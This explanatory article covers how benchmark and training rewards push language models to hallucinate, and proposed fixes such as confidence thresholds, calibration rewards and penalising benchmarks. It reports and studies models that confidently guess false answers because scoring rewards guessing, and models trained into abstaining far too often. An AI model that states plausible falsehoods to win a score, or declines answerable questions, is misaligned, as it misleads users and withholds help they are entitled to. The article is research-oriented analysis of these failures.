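Little is known about how much worse this is than human work. Of these studies, only METR's includes a human comparison, in which maintainers rejected about a third of 47 human patches. Vasudevan and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline among their limitations, and the τ-bench and AgentPex audits covered only AI agents. Human staff also misquote policies and skip consent forms, so a company can't tell from these figures whether an agent would break more rules than its current staff.

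## Should an admission of uncertainty earn credit?

A score of zero can hide differences between answers, just as a pass can. Suppose a customer asks whether her lamp is still under warranty. One agent says it can't tell, and another invents a warranty. A right-or-wrong score gives both 0, although only the second has misled her.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scores of this kind reward models for hallucinating, that is, for confidently stating plausible falsehoods. They trace the first hallucinations to an earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text but can't learn one-off facts because they follow no pattern. They use the argument about scoring to explain why hallucinations persist after that stage. Their later version in the journal Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes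 hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment and a more developed remedy.

### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" because it has some chance of being right. OpenAI's announcement *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average.

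Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right when told never to abstain | 21.8% | 20.2% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The last row shows that greater knowledge doesn't explain its lead, because GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead when both models had to guess.

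This shows what scoring by accuracy rewards, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from such scoring. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on this test than the older o4-mini, so developers evidently don't choose models by accuracy alone.

### Ten popular benchmarks

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Those nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics and the software benchmark SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

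WildBench was the exception. It uses a model judge to mark replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" could earn a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn a 5 or 6.

The survey covers the tests that leaderboards feature most prominently. Some less prominent tests do credit uncertainty, such as one on social bias that includes questions where "unknown" is the correct answer. But the general pattern had changed little a year later, when *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave no credit for declining to answer.

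### A penalty that sets a threshold

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the threshold, t. With t at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) If the model is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer.

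| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The Nature version points out that the same rule can take the form of partial credit. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

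Exams have long penalized wrong answers. The American SAT once did, and so have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions to the model should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice. A single model can then adapt to any penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will do best under one penalty and a bold model under another.

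Their experiment tested whether this would favour a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
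| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that penalised errors, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The higher scores came mostly from the penalty itself, since a penalty of 1 favoured the safeguard even when the models weren't told about it. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, because they could adjust to it. GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once it was told that it would lose a point for each error.

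But the models didn't adjust enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way, with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q².

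If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model can't gain from misstating its confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but only 0.27 if it states 0.9 or 0.3.

If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. Without the c at the start of the formula, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, more than the −0.24 expected from an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right.

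Some other measures of calibration fail even with c included. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises confident errors without limit. With it, the honest 60% answer has an expected reward of about −0.07, so the absurd answer still earns more.

Training with this reward is like training with the threshold rule at every threshold at once. Multiplying the threshold rule by 1 − t makes a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t. If a program releases an answer only when the stated confidence q exceeds t, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. These are exactly half of Damani and colleagues' rewards.

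### What training on confidence achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared their reward with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

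Their main measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.2.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
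| Pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass or fail, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the pass-or-fail model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

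The pass-or-fail model is a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to state its confidence. The second model is a fairer comparison, and the advantage over it is much smaller. In mathematics there was no advantage, since both methods had a calibration error of 0.10 and the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tests, an average calibration error of 0.21 is still too large for a user to take the stated confidence at face value.

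Low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but nobody can use that figure to decide which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. They would often prefer the model to withhold such answers, since some users ignore warnings.

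### Different uses need different thresholds

The right confidence threshold depends on what an error costs. Suppose passing a refund request to a human colleague costs a company $4, and a wrong refund costs it $20 on average. If the agent's confidence is c, handling the request automatically has an expected cost of $20 × (1 − c), which is below $4 only if the agent is more than 80% sure. If a wrong refund cost $400, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure.

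Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, similarly argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in programming. A developer can run the program and discard it if it doesn't work, whereas someone who asks for a fact often has no quick way to check the answer.

A benchmark's instructions can specify how confident a model should be before it answers, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify this. A model that performs well when the penalties are stated may therefore still misjudge how much caution an ordinary question requires. If the model instead reports its confidence accurately, each user can apply their own threshold, which avoids part of this problem.

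### When models stop answering

Credit for abstaining can also make a model abstain too much. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for "I don't know" on medical multiple-choice questions. With a credit of 0.3, a 2-billion-parameter model stopped answering altogether. With the same credit, a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it abstained on 41% of questions. On open-ended questions the training had little effect, because the models abstained too rarely for the credit to reinforce it.

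*KARL* (2026) explains how group-relative training can cause the collapse. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Early in training, the model often fails to answer a question correctly in any of several attempts. If three attempts are wrong answers and one is an abstention, the abstention scores above the group's average and gets an advantage of about +1.7. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has found any right answers. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and learning stops.

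Reducing the credit for abstaining doesn't help in such a group. The training divides by the spread of the rewards, so an abstention worth −0.9 would get the same advantage of +1.7.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained agents that search for information, instead adjusts the credit for declining to each question. Declining earns 0.2 if the agent has an estimated 80% chance of answering correctly, and 0.8 if the chance is 20%. This discourages abstention on easy questions, but it fixes the threshold at 50%, where answering and declining are worth the same. The agent also receives a penalty if it declines too often overall.

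Rewarding stated confidence avoids the trap more directly, because the model always answers. But the p² formula rewards improvement only weakly when a model is nearly always wrong. Raising p from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.05 to the expected pass-or-fail reward but only 0.0025 to p². *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that correctness should have more weight than calibration. If correctness counts double, the expected reward becomes p + p², and the same improvement adds 0.0525.

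### Benchmarks that penalise errors

The most prominent benchmark with an error penalty is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, but don't state the penalty. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

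An answer that is accurate but not precise enough, such as 25 when the correct answer is 24.8, counts as neither right nor wrong. At the benchmark's launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro once led with a score of 13, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 10. Their accuracies were 54% and 43%, which implies that about 41% and 33% of their answers were wrong.

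| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 43 | 0 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | −69 | −56 | 0 |

The last row assumes that neither model would have changed its answers if told about the larger penalty. Stating the penalty would make that assumption unnecessary, but people comparing models would still have to agree on a penalty.

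Scores have since risen sharply. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and, given its score, about 12% incorrectly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is more than half, which suggests that it leads mainly because of its high accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. A model with low accuracy can also do well on this measure by abstaining, and a small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate.

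Artificial Analysis also combines benchmarks into an overall index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, answering one more question correctly can lower a model's index score. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it then answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). The combined contribution of the two measures to the index falls slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00.

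Penalties now apply to some professional tasks too. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey checks each document against its sources and gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. But another 10% of the overall index still comes from plain accuracy on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

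Stating a threshold helps only if models act on it, and several trials found that they often don't. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for errors and found that models kept answering, so their scores fell far below zero on hard questions. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models' responses to instructions depended heavily on the wording. The instructions that worked for GPT-4o had so little effect on Gemma 3 27B that the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find a better one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that GPT-4o abstained too often, declining to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess, with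 a 25% chance of being right, would have cleared that threshold.

Moon separated the effects of the wording and the threshold, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. A tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the threshold.

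Poor self-knowledge was only part of the cause. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models may do better, since the four in the Nature experiment abstained more as the threshold rose.

Training can teach a small model to respond to a stated confidence threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt failed. Suppose two of four attempts are wrong, and each wrong attempt scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the advantages +1 for right attempts and −1 for wrong ones at both thresholds, so the model can't learn that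 the higher threshold carries a larger penalty for errors.

He and colleagues removed that division, as Damani and colleagues had done. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds. By the end, at a threshold of 0.9, a right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9. The scaling did not change the break-even point.

They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. But a model that followed the rule perfectly would be right on at least 90% of the questions it answered at the highest threshold, so it was still answering too many. Models trained with the earlier method barely changed as the threshold rose.

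A program can also apply the threshold outside the model by withholding any answer whose estimated chance of being right is too low. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers, but the estimates have to be accurate. When Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".
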